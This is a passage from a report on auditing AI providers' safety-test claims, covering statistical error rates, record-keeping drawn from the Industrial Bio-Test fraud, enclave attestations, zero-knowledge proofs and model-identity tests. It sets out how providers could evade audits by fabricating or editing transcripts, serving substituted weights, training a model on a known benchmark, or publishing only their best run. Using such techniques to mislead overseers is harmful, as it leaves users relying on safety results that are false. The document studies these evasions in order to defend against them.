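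- The model, here meaning a statistical model, is the set of assumptions about how the evidence arises, for example that each answer is independent of the others.

The assumptions matter as much as the tolerance. The cut-off of 16 gives a false-accusation rate of 4.8% if the answers are independent. But if the 1,000 requests are really 200 requests in five wordings each, and the model treats all five wordings alike, harmful answers come in groups of five. The same cut-off then gives a false-accusation rate of about 14%.

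In an identity test, the auditor also has to decide which differences from the trusted copy to accept as honest. Providers may legitimately choose their own sampling settings or system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore calibrates its test on 16 to 19 honest configurations in each experiment. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) excluded one software package from their main set of honest configurations because running a model with it changed the output about as much as a reduction in numerical precision that they wanted to detect. They say that the end user must decide whether such differences are acceptable.

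An auditor checking a testing claim should usually allow fewer differences than one checking only which model a provider serves. A provider that rewrites the system prompt still serves the same model, but may no longer serve the configuration it tested.

### Presuming the claim true or false

If the auditor presumes that the claim is true, the null hypothesis is that the model answers at most 1% of such requests harmfully. The 5% tolerance then limits false accusations but not false clearances.

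Presuming compliance also gives the provider little reason to cooperate, because a lack of evidence leaves the presumption in place. Cen and Alur find this problem in New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. They say the law calls for "statistically significant" audits without naming the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is compliance, employers do best by releasing as little data as they can.

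If the auditor presumes that the claim is false, the provider has to supply enough evidence to show otherwise. The 5% error rate then limits the chance of confirming a false claim. An honest provider's claim may go unconfirmed much more than 5% of the time.

The auditor can't simply swap the two hypotheses, because a true rate of 1.01% would make the claim false, and no realistic number of requests could distinguish it from 1%. The auditor therefore has to state the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin, and use an equivalence test to see whether the evidence rules out a difference of that size. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of statistical practice, advises fixing the margin in advance. Otherwise the auditor could choose one that suits the result.

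Suppose the auditor decides that a true rate of 2% or more would be a serious misstatement. A full equivalence test would also check for a rate well below the claimed one, but only the upper limit matters here. The null hypothesis is now that the true rate is at least 2%. A model with a rate of exactly 2% gives 12 or fewer harmful answers in about 3.8% of re-runs and 13 or fewer in about 6.4%, so the auditor can confirm the claim if the re-run gives 12 or fewer.

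| Harmful answers in 1,000 | Verdict if presumed true | Verdict if presumed false | Probability at a true rate of 1% | Probability at a true rate of 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 or fewer | Claim stands | Confirmed to be below 2% | 79.3% | 3.8% |
| 13 to 15 | Claim stands | Not confirmed | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| 16 or more | Judged false | Not confirmed | 4.8% | 84.6% |

If the model gives 13 to 15 harmful answers, the side with the burden of proof cannot prove its case. An auditor can also run both tests and report such a result as undecided.

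The auditor's presumption affects how long an audit the provider wants. If the auditor presumes the claim false and sends only 200 requests, the provider needs a perfect score to have the claim confirmed, and a model with a true failure rate of 1% gets one about 13% of the time. With 50 requests, even a perfect score is not enough. An honest provider therefore has a reason to allow a longer audit. If the auditor presumes the claim true, a short audit protects the provider.

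The laws described earlier differ on this point. California's SB 53 requires the state to show that a statement was false before penalizing it. The FTC's substantiation rule is closer to presuming the claim false, although the FTC still has to prove that the company's support was missing or inadequate.

An auditor can use different presumptions for different parts of the claim. The provider holds nearly all the evidence of whether a test took place, so it makes sense to require the provider to prove that it did. The auditor can measure the model's present behaviour directly, so it is easier to defend a presumption that the provider's claims about that behaviour are true.

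### Why surviving an audit is not proof

Suppose an auditor presumes that the claim is true and sends only 50 requests. To keep false accusations below 5%, the auditor must set the cut-off at three harmful answers, and a model that actually gives harmful answers 2% of the time will stay below that cut-off in about 92% of audits. The auditor could truthfully report "no significant discrepancy", and many readers would take this as confirmation. Cen and Alur warn that a test can reject a null hypothesis at a stated significance level but cannot confirm one that way.

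*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies this caution to shadow APIs, which claim to offer access to well-known models. It uses an identity test from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). The paper warns that finding no difference between a shadow API and the official one does not certify that the shadow API is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled requests.

Even a large sample can't reveal that a provider invented a figure if the figure happens to be right. The equivalence test likewise can show that the model's rate is below 2%, but not that the provider ran the claimed safety test.

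Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, build both presumptions into one audit. The first null hypothesis is that the model meets a minimum standard on every sufficiently common type of request. The second is that the auditor's search will find a type on which the model falls short. The model fails if the evidence rejects the first hypothesis and passes only if the evidence rejects the second, so a provider can't pass just because the auditor ran out of time. But passing shows only that this auditor's search didn't succeed. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing certifies the model more generally if the search would eventually find any failure that exists, but this guarantee holds only as the auditor's budget grows without limit.

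An auditor with plenty of data may reject a claim over a difference too small to matter. The null hypothesis in Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, is that the hosted model behaves identically to the trusted copy on every prompt, and almost any change to the serving configuration makes that false. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested six outside services that offered a DeepSeek model and found that all six differed from the developer's own service. The size of the difference did not predict the services' scores on either of two capability benchmarks, though six services are too few to show much about the relationship. Wu and colleagues also stress that their test can't show what changed or whether anyone intended it. An auditor who wants to know whether the safety results still apply needs to define the allowed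 difference in terms of harmful answers.

### Setting the threshold by the costs

Suppose auditors examine 100 true claims and 100 false ones. With a false-accusation rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, they reject 5 true claims and accept 20 false ones. If they lower the false-accusation rate to 1% and detection falls to 60%, they reject 1 true claim and accept 40 false ones. The stricter rule prevents 4 false accusations but adds 20 false clearances, so it is worth using only if a false accusation does more than five times as much harm as a false clearance.

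The comparison also depends on what share of the claims are true. With 180 true claims and 20 false ones, the stricter rule avoids about 7 false accusations and adds 4 false clearances. That makes it the better rule even if a false accusation does somewhat less harm than a false clearance.

To derive a threshold from the costs, let A be the cost of a false accusation, C the cost of a false clearance, and p the probability, given all the evidence, that the claim is false. Judging the claim false has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and letting it pass has an expected cost of pC. The auditor should judge it false when pC is larger than (1 − p)A, which means when

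p > A / (A + C).

If the two errors are equally costly, the threshold is 50%. If a false accusation costs ten times as much, it is about 91%.

To turn this into a cut-off for the re-run, the auditor needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed count is if the claim is false than if it is true. The odds that the claim is false equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the number of false claims per true claim. The auditor should therefore judge the claim false when

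likelihood ratio > (A / C) × (true claims / false claims).

Suppose half of all claims are false, and the rate of harmful answers is 1% when a claim is true and 2% when it is false. In a test of 1,000 requests, 16 harmful answers are then about three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Each additional harmful answer roughly doubles this likelihood ratio. The table shows the best cut-off for this test under different costs.

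| Cost of a false accusation compared with a false clearance | Judge the claim false at | False-accusation rate | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fifth as much | 13 or more | 20.7% | 96.2% |
| The same | 15 or more | 8.2% | 89.7% |
| Five times as much | 17 or more | 2.6% | 78.2% |
| Ten times as much | 18 or more | 1.4% | 70.5% |

An auditor who adopts the conventional 5% limit out of habit is still making a judgement about the relative harm of false accusations and false clearances. The limit gives a cut-off of 16, which is the best choice only if a false accusation is between about 1.5 and 3 times as harmful as a false clearance. If only one claim in ten is false, that cut-off is best only if a false accusation is between about a sixth and a third as harmful.

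Auditors can rarely measure exactly how much harm each kind of error would do. A false accusation can lose a provider sales and damage the auditor's credibility. A false clearance leaves people relying on safety results that may be wrong, which is much worse for a bioweapons test than for a test of help with credit-card fraud. The harm also depends on what the auditor does with the result. If the auditor responds to 13 harmful answers only by asking for the test logs, a mistake takes up some of an honest provider's staff time. Publicly finding the claim false would do more harm if the auditor were mistaken, so it needs a higher cut-off.

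Collecting more data can reduce both error rates at once. With 2,000 requests and a cut-off of 32, the false-accusation rate falls to about 0.8% and the chance of detecting a true rate of 2% rises to about 92%.

### Error rates and standards of proof

In most American civil cases, the party bringing the case must show that its allegation is more likely than not true. If the allegation is that a testing claim is false, p must exceed 50%, which is also the threshold if the two errors are treated as equally bad. Some civil allegations require "clear and convincing" evidence, and criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Both standards are higher, but courts have not settled on a number for either.

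A 5% false-accusation rate means that audits wrongly reject 5% of true claims. It is not a standard of proof, because a court wants to know the probability that this particular claim is false. A result that is significant at the 5% level doesn't make the allegation 95% likely to be true, and if false claims are rare enough, the allegation may still be less than 50% likely to be true.

Courts consider error rates when deciding whether to hear an expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made federal trial judges responsible for checking that scientific testimony is reliable. It suggested asking whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, what standards govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The Court did not set a maximum error rate. State courts follow their own rules, and New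 York courts still judge new scientific methods mainly by whether specialists generally accept them.

An auditor preparing for such questions needs to know how often the method wrongly flags honest providers in practice, which may differ from the rate it was designed to have. *API-TAIL* aimed for 5% and then measured false alarms on 26 real services, which it had classed as honest based on their documentation and a short test. The highest rate was 6.9%. Wu and colleagues included the developer's own service as a control, and their test correctly found no difference, but one correct result gives little information about the error rate. To support a rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, a method would have to test 59 independent honest services without a false alarm.

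*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) points out that legal rules separate the admissibility of evidence from its evidential value. A judge could admit a re-run with a well-measured error rate and still give it little weight, for example because the auditor used milder requests than the provider did.

### The error levels that published methods use

Most published methods for auditing hosted models use a tolerable error rate of 5%. The methods in the table test a model's identity, except Zhou and colleagues' method, which tests for performance failures.

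| Method | Limit on false accusations | Basis for the level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | 5% per test | Convention |
| Zhu and colleagues | 5% per test | Convention |
| *Real Money, Fake Models* | 5% per test | Convention |
| *API-TAIL* | 5% for each honest configuration used in calibration; 10% for each real honest service | Convention for the 5%; the 10% is the paper's own limit |
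| Wu and colleagues | 5% for all the services together | Convention, with a correction for testing several services |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 1% | Argued for: false accusations may be costly |
| Zhou and colleagues | Set by the auditor | Left to the auditor |

Karvonen and colleagues give a reason for choosing a stricter level, but they don't estimate the costs or derive 1% from them. Statisticians disagree about the conventional 5%. Patra and Jha describe proposals to lower it to 0.5%, to justify a level case by case, and to abandon statistical significance altogether. In 2021 a task force of the American Statistical Association defended significance tests as valid when researchers apply and interpret them properly. For an audit that could lead to a fine, justifying the level case by case seems the most defensible option, because the provider can then challenge the reasoning.

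Limiting the rate of false accusations doesn't determine how often a test detects a real difference. With false accusations limited to 5%, Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the altered models in their simulations. Wu and colleagues planned for a 90% chance of detecting a stated minimum difference, which took about 600 requests per service. Detecting a difference a third as large would have taken about 1,900.

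## Checking that the tests were run

An auditor can't catch an invented test result by querying the hosted model if the result happens to be right, so the auditor needs evidence from the time of the test. Drug and pesticide regulators learned this in the 1970s, when they discovered that a laboratory they relied on had made up some of its results.

### Industrial Bio-Test and Good Laboratory Practice

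Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Northbrook, Illinois, tested chemicals on animals for manufacturers, which passed the results to US regulators as evidence of safety. It was then the country's largest private laboratory and did more than a third of the toxicology tests done in private laboratories. The company kept real rats, but its staff invented data to fill gaps. An assistant toxicologist testified that he had watched his supervisor make up body weights for periods with no records. Staff also replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it.

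In 1976 the US Food and Drug Administration found inconsistent data in one of the laboratory's studies and began to examine others. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later judged 801 of the laboratory's pesticide tests invalid, according to *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1983). In 1981 a grand jury charged four men with fraud (*United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra*, US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois). The charges concerned a two-year rat study of an antibacterial ingredient in soap. Prosecutors alleged that many of the rats had spent far less than two years in the study and that the report understated how many had died.

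Three former officials were found guilty in October 1983, as Circuit Judge Cudahy noted in the opinion on their appeal. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that later tests by other laboratories had proven the products safe. If that is right, a regulator who only repeated the tests would have had no reason to suspect fraud.

The FDA issued its Good Laboratory Practice rules in December 1978, and they took effect the following June. *Part I*, the background page for the FDA's inspection programme, attributes the rules to 1970s inspections that found substandard safety studies. The EPA (1983) set similar standards, which it had proposed after learning of the allegations against Industrial Bio-Test.

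Under the FDA's rules, a laboratory must approve a written protocol before a study begins and establish the identity of the substance it tests. Staff must record raw data promptly, and any correction must leave the original entry legible. A quality assurance unit, separate from the people running the study, checks the work. The laboratory must archive its records and open them to FDA inspectors. The rules, which appear on the University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance* page, also let the FDA disqualify a laboratory and disclose the disqualification publicly.

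These rules make it harder to invent results, but a laboratory can follow them all and still run a poor study, as ENSSER, a European network of scientists, argues in a letter to the EU's food-safety authority. Fraud also continued after the first rules were introduced. The letter cites the case of another contractor, Craven Labs, in the 1990s.

### Records of an AI test run

Each of the laboratory rules has a counterpart in AI testing. The table lists records that an auditor could request from the invented provider.

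| Laboratory practice | Record of an AI test | How hard it is to forge afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protocol approved beforehand | Signed test plan naming the checkpoint, serving configuration, requests, grader and number of attempts | Hard if an outsider received a fingerprint of the plan before the run; otherwise easy |
| Identity of the tested substance | Fingerprint (hash) of the checkpoint's weights | Hard if an outsider received it before the run; otherwise easy |
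| Raw data | Full transcripts with times, settings, errors and repeated attempts | Easy to edit, unless an outsider holds a fingerprint of the originals |
| Measurements | The grader's version, and its score and verdict for every answer | Easy to edit, but the auditor can run the same grader again |
| Equipment records | Compute logs: start and end times, chips used, amount of text generated, cloud bills | Harder, because several systems, and sometimes another company, hold copies |
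| Separate quality unit | Report by a reviewer who neither built nor tested the model | Depends on the reviewer's independence |
| Inspection of the laboratory | Separate interviews with the people who planned, ran and graded the test | Hard if several people would have to tell the same invented story |

Compute logs are useful because they have to match the transcripts. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the 1,000 answers average 400 tokens, the test generated 400,000 tokens. A server that produces 200 tokens a second needs about 33 minutes for that, so the provider would need to explain a log showing a three-minute job. It may have split the work among a dozen servers, for example, which a verifier can confirm from those servers' logs.

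An auditor cannot tell from transcripts, grader outputs and electricity bills whether the provider ran the test on a different checkpoint, because the records would be genuine either way. Only the fingerprint of the weights ties them to the model named in the claim, so the auditor should look for it in the run's own log, not only on the report's cover page.

Auditors can also consider what a provider would gain by forging records. Industrial Bio-Test's studies lasted up to two years, so inventing data saved a lot of work. A test with 1,000 short requests costs very little to run, so a provider has little reason to invent all the results and more reason to change a few embarrassing answers. Inventing all the results is more tempting for tests that need weeks of work by biologists or security experts. For those tests, auditors should put more weight on contracts, payments and interviews with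 the experts.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file of any size. Changing even one of a model's billions of weights changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share a hash with the commonly used hash functions. An auditor who has a checkpoint's hash can therefore recognise that exact file later without having seen the weights.

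The hash identifies a specific file, so it will differ if the provider saves the same weights in another format or at lower numerical precision, even though the model answers almost identically. The test record should therefore state which file the provider hashed and how it converted that file for use.

A hash alone also doesn't show when it was made. The provider could train a checkpoint today, hash it and date the hash last March. To prevent this, the provider can send the hash to the auditor before the test or publish it in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The hash is then a commitment, meaning that the provider can reveal the file later but can't swap it for another.

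A provider that commits to a short test result by publishing its hash can give the result away. If the result is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, anyone can hash all 1,001 possibilities and see which one matches. To prevent this, the provider should append a long random number to the result before hashing and reveal the two together.

The same technique works for transcripts that the provider doesn't want to publish. The provider hashes each of the 1,000 transcripts, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes those combinations, and repeats this until a single hash is left, which it gives to the auditor. This structure is called a Merkle tree. If the auditor later asks for transcript 417, the provider hands it over with ten of the other hashes, which are enough to recompute the final one. If the provider had substituted a different transcript, the result wouldn't match the hash the auditor already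 has.

The provider has to commit to all the transcripts before the auditor chooses which to inspect. Otherwise the provider could repair only the ones the auditor chose.

### Sampled inspection

An auditor can read 1,000 transcripts, but comparing each with server logs or repeating it on the original checkpoint takes longer, so an auditor will often check a random sample. Suppose the provider's run crashed after 950 requests and an employee wrote the other 50 transcripts by hand, much as Industrial Bio-Test's staff filled in missing weights. The fabricated share, f, is then 5%.

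A randomly chosen transcript is genuine with probability 1 − f. If the auditor makes n independent choices, all of them are genuine with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. As long as the auditor recognises any fabrication that turns up, the chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

To make this chance at least P, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f).

With f = 5% and P = 95%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 checks. An auditor who never draws the same transcript twice needs only 57 from a file of 1,000. When f is small, 3/f is a good approximation of the number of checks needed for P = 95%.

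A provider can change its result with far fewer than 50 fabrications. Suppose the model gave 30 harmful answers in 1,000 transcripts, and the provider replaced 20 of them with harmless ones to report 10. Then f is 2%, and 59 checks would expose the fraud only about 70% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 149 checks, or 138 if no transcript is checked twice. If the true count was 15 and the provider replaced only five answers, the auditor would have to check 450 transcripts for the same 95% chance. Random sampling is much worse at finding a few well-chosen edits than at finding widespread fabrication. A better way to catch a few edits is to compare the whole file automatically with a commitment that the provider made as soon as the run ended.

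The auditor may also fail to recognise a fabrication. If the chance of recognising one is r, each check exposes fraud with probability f × r, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fr)ⁿ. In the table, f is still 5%.

| Chance of recognising a fabricated transcript | Chance that 59 checks expose at least one | Checks needed for 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95% | 59 |
| 50% | 78% | 119 |
| 20% | 45% | 299 |
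| 10% | 26% | 598 |

These figures optimistically assume that the auditor has a separate chance of success with each fabrication. A provider would probably produce all its false transcripts in the same way. If the auditor's method has a 50% chance of working on all of them and a 50% chance of working on none, 59 checks expose the fraud about 48% of the time, not 78%. More checks of the same kind cannot raise this above 50%. The auditor would do better to add a different kind of check, such as comparing the transcripts with the cloud company's bills.

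Genuine records can look suspicious because clocks on different servers disagree and engineers restart failed jobs. If 1% of genuine transcripts appear fabricated, checking 59 transcripts will flag at least one for about 45% of honest providers. One odd transcript justifies questions to the provider, and perhaps a larger sample, but not a finding of fraud.

### Confirmatory assessment

AI developers have their own term for outside checks on tests they have already done. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an association of large AI developers, defines a confirmatory assessment as one that examines how the developer conducted its assessments and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. A robustness assessment, by contrast, applies the outsider's own methods. The Forum describes confirmatory work of several kinds:

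- Replication testing repeats important evaluations to see whether the results hold.
- Methodology review asks whether a test measures what the developer says it measures, for example whether a quiz about microbes reveals anything about the ability to make a weapon.
- Holistic review follows the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough.

An assessor could review a test's methodology from documents alone without learning whether anyone ran the test. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this kind of review can't catch errors that appear only when the test runs. Replication involves running the test, but it shows what result the test gives now, so it wouldn't expose a made-up result that happened to be correct. An auditor who reads that a company "passed a confirmatory assessment" should therefore ask whether the assessor saw the original transcripts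 and logs, and who chose them.

The Forum says that assessors most often replicate results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. This is a sensible way to find mistakes in limited time, but a provider can predict which results assessors will check and take more care with those. Assessors can remove that advantage by also inspecting a random sample of the remaining records. The calculation above is valid only for a random sample.

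### Attestable Audits

An auditor who uses records and interviews is relying on evidence the provider controls. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside secure hardware that neither the provider nor the auditor can tamper with. This hardware is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside. A chip in the computer holds a secret signing key that nobody can extract. The chip uses this key to sign attestations, which include hashes of the software the enclave loaded.

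The test proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit program and the test data. They don't have to show either to the provider.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The chip signs an attestation that contains the public key and the hashes of the loaded software.
3. The provider and the auditor each check the attestation. The provider then encrypts the model's weights, and the auditor encrypts the program and data, so that only the enclave can open them.
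4. The enclave runs the audit program on the model in a sandbox, a restricted area from which neither can interfere with the rest of the system. It releases one overall result, such as "10 harmful answers in 1,000".
5. The enclave hashes the weights, and also the audit program and data. The chip signs an attestation with these hashes, and the enclave publishes it in a public log together with the result.

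Schnabl and colleagues describe the attestation as binding the result to the hashes, but in their pseudocode the chip signs only the two hashes, and the enclave publishes the result separately. Somebody who controlled the publication could then put a different number beside a valid signature. An implementer should prevent this by including the result in the signed data.

A user can later check that an answer comes from the audited model. The provider loads the model into a new enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ. The user verifies the enclave's attestation before sending an encrypted request. The enclave returns the answer with a second attestation that links the model's hash, the request, the answer and the audit result. If the answer is harmful, the user can show it to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

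To check an attestation, a verifier has to confirm that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the software's hash matches a version the verifier trusts, and that the attestation contains a fresh random number the verifier supplied (Bicakci, 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*). Without the random number, a provider could replay an old attestation from a time when the right software was running.

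Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and used it to test the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering summarisation, general knowledge and toxic language. Their enclaves had no access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models, so the test ran on ordinary processors.

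| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary processor, with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of cores, without enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, without enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7 times in their text, but this matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from doing without a GPU, and the enclave itself multiplies the cost by about 2.2.

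For the invented provider's 400,000 tokens, the prototype would take about two and a half days and cost $23. A GPU would do the same work in 33 minutes for 48 cents. At this size the cost hardly matters, but the leading hosted models are probably far too large for the prototype's hardware. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold, although they didn't measure this. They noted in 2025 that such enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, as very large models require. Bicakci describes a more recent commercial service from Microsoft that runs language models inside enclaves and publishes which model and system prompt it has approved.

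To fit the model into memory, Schnabl and colleagues had to quantize it, storing each weight with fewer digits. An enclave can also quantize a model and attest that the smaller version came from the full one, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. On the general-knowledge benchmark, the quantized model in the enclave answered 51.4% of questions correctly, against 58.9% for the less compressed version on the GPU. Their rates of toxic answers were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%, a difference of one answer in 500. If a provider tests the small version and serves the large one, the attested result is only an estimate of how the served model would have done.

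The method also requires trust in the hardware's manufacturer, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have broken enclaves, for example by giving a processor false information about how much memory it has. Running the audit on hardware from several manufacturers would protect the result, since an attacker would have to break every manufacturer's enclave to fake it consistently. But every enclave would hold the weights and test questions, so breaking one would be enough to leak them.

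### Zero-knowledge proofs of evaluation

A provider can avoid relying on special hardware by supplying a mathematical proof. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement might be "the weights with this hash give this score on these requests", and the weights stay secret. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this verifiable testing. In its comparison, enclaves have low overhead but depend on the hardware vendor, whereas zero-knowledge proofs have higher overhead but depend only on cryptographic assumptions.

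*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) describes a system for producing such proofs for many kinds of model. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier. The provider first translates the model into a very long list of arithmetic constraints. Software uses this list to generate a large key for making proofs and a small key for checking them. The provider then runs the test as usual and saves each input and output. For every pair, it makes a proof that the weights with the published hash turn that input into that output.

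Finally, the provider bundles the proofs. It can publish them all, which lets anyone recalculate the score but reveals every answer. Or it can publish only one further proof, which shows that the individual proofs are valid and that the score follows from them. For the invented provider's claim, this final proof would also have to cover the classifier that judged the answers, or readers would have to trust the figure of 10 without proof.

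Making these proofs was very slow in 2024. The largest language model for which South and colleagues report detailed measurements had 250,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. One proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to make and required a 219-gigabyte proving key, although checking it took less than three seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for each token it generates, so proving 400,000 tokens one after another at that speed would take about 35 years. Providers can make the proofs in parallel, but they would still have to pay for the computing.

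*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) aims at much larger models and adds a safeguard. The auditor announces the scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after both steps. The developer can't adjust the model to suit them, because changed weights would no longer match the commitment. The developer then runs the committed model on the texts and proves the score, and the auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

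| | South and colleagues | Liang and colleagues, smaller models | Liang and colleagues, largest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 250,000 | 1.1–1.5 billion | 13 billion |
| What one proof covers | One generated token | Scoring a 512-token text | Scoring a 512-token text |
| Proving time | 46 minutes | 41–59 seconds | 131 seconds |
| Committing to the weights | Part of the proof | 138–206 seconds, once | About half an hour, once |
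| Checking time | 2.7 seconds | Under half a second | Under half a second |

There has been real progress, but less than the table suggests. South and colleagues made complete proofs. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on one GPU, using synthetic inputs, and added up the times, some of which they estimated from measurements at other sizes. They have not reported timing a complete evaluation. If their figures hold, proving scores for 1,000 texts on the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 36 hours on that GPU.

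The score also differs from the one in the invented claim. Liang and colleagues mainly measure the probability the model assigns to a given text. Their proposed safety check could, for example, measure the probability the model assigns to a refusal after a harmful request. That probability is related to how often the model would give a harmful answer, but it is not the same. To prove "10 harmful answers in 1,000", the developer would also have to prove the generation and grading of the answers.

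In April 2026 Bicakci judged that zero-knowledge proofs still required too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters. The estimates for 13 billion parameters, published in October, don't contradict this. An auditor of a large hosted model can realistically ask for committed records and, increasingly, enclaves. Proofs are an option for small models, such as a classifier that filters requests or grades answers.

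### What a verified run leaves open

An enclave or a proof can establish that a particular program ran on particular weights and gave a particular result, but not that the test was any good. If the provider chose 1,000 mild requests, the resulting low score will still come with a valid signature. South and colleagues point out that a developer could also train a model to do well on a known benchmark, then pass every cryptographic check with it. Choosing the requests after the commitment, as Liang and colleagues do, prevents training on those exact requests, but not on similar ones.

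The audit program and its hash also have to cover the whole serving configuration. Otherwise a provider could attest to a test run with strict filters and then serve the same weights without filters.

A valid attestation also does not show that the tests were run only once, because a provider can obtain an attestation for every run and publish only the one with the best results.

The provider may also serve users different weights from the ones it tested. South and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A company could train one version of a model for safety, report that version's results, and serve a more capable version without that training. In their system, a user can challenge any answer, and the provider then has to prove that the committed weights produce it. By the same formula for sampled inspection, if the provider uses other weights for 5% of its answers,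 59 random challenges have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those answers.

A challenge to a substituted answer exposes the substitution only if the committed model would have answered differently. If a provider used a cheaper model to answer "no" and the committed model also answers "no", the provider can still pass, because the proof shows only that the committed weights can produce that answer, not that the provider ran them when the user asked. Such coincidences are less likely with longer answers. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave avoids the problem by attesting to each answer as it is produced, but the provider has to agree to serve the model that way. If the provider doesn't, the auditor has to rely on identity tests.

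## Checking that the hosted model is the tested model

The invented provider may have a perfect record of its test, with a hash of the checkpoint's weights, all 1,000 transcripts and matching compute logs, but that record is no evidence about the risk to users if the provider then serves a different model. Suppose the tested checkpoint gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests and a cheaper substitute gives them to 5%. If the provider sends every request to the substitute, users face five times the reported rate. If it sends a quarter of requests to the substitute and the rest to the tested checkpoint, the overall rate is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%, double the reported rate.

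A provider might serve a smaller or more heavily quantized model to save money, but a mismatch can also be accidental. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It kept the model from choosing the most likely next tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The fault was in the serving software, so checking only the weights could have missed it.

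### The trusted reference

An identity test compares the hosted model's answers with a trusted reference, which has to be the tested checkpoint or something known to behave like it. The auditor may be able to get one of these:

- The weights. With these the auditor can generate any number of answers in any configuration. Anyone can download an open-weight model. For a closed one, the provider has to grant access, and the auditor should compare the file's hash with the hash in the test record.
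- A trusted endpoint, meaning another service known to run the right model. This is usually the developer's own.
- Stored answers that the right model gave at an earlier time, together with the settings used.

Comparison with a trusted endpoint works well for checking a cloud company that resells another firm's model. It doesn't work for the hypothetical provider, which hosts the model it trained, because the only official endpoint is the one under audit. Comparing that endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones can reveal a change, but it won't show that the provider has served the wrong model since the first day.

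The 1,000 transcripts from the safety test are also stored answers, but they make a poor reference because they contain only one answer per request and the provider knows every request. The auditor would get a better reference by having the tested checkpoint answer a few dozen ordinary prompts about ten times each during the original test, ideally inside secure hardware so that the provider never sees the prompts. However, nobody can add a prompt or a configuration to this set later. An auditor with no reference of any kind should record the model's identity as not verifiable.

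### Tests that compare text

Model Equality Testing, published by Gao and colleagues in 2024, is the starting point for the later methods. The auditor sends the same prompts to the reference and to the hosted model, collects several answers from each, and asks whether the two sets could have come from one source. To measure this, the test uses a string kernel, a rule that scores how similar two pieces of text are. The kernel k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. The distance between the two sources is then

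MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)],

where p and p′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, q and q′ are two answers from the hosted model, and E means the average. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy.

Suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and "yes" makes up 90% of the reference model's answers and 60% of the hosted model's. Two reference answers then match 82% of the time, two hosted answers match 52% of the time, and a reference answer matches a hosted answer 58% of the time. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. It would average zero for identical models. To find out whether chance could explain the distance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the original ones.

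Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia snippet, with about ten answers per prompt. Besides quantized models, the test detected fine-tuning (further training) more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. It detected a swap for an unrelated model every time, and a swap between two closely related Llama models about three times in four. It was much worse at detecting when the only change was storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32.

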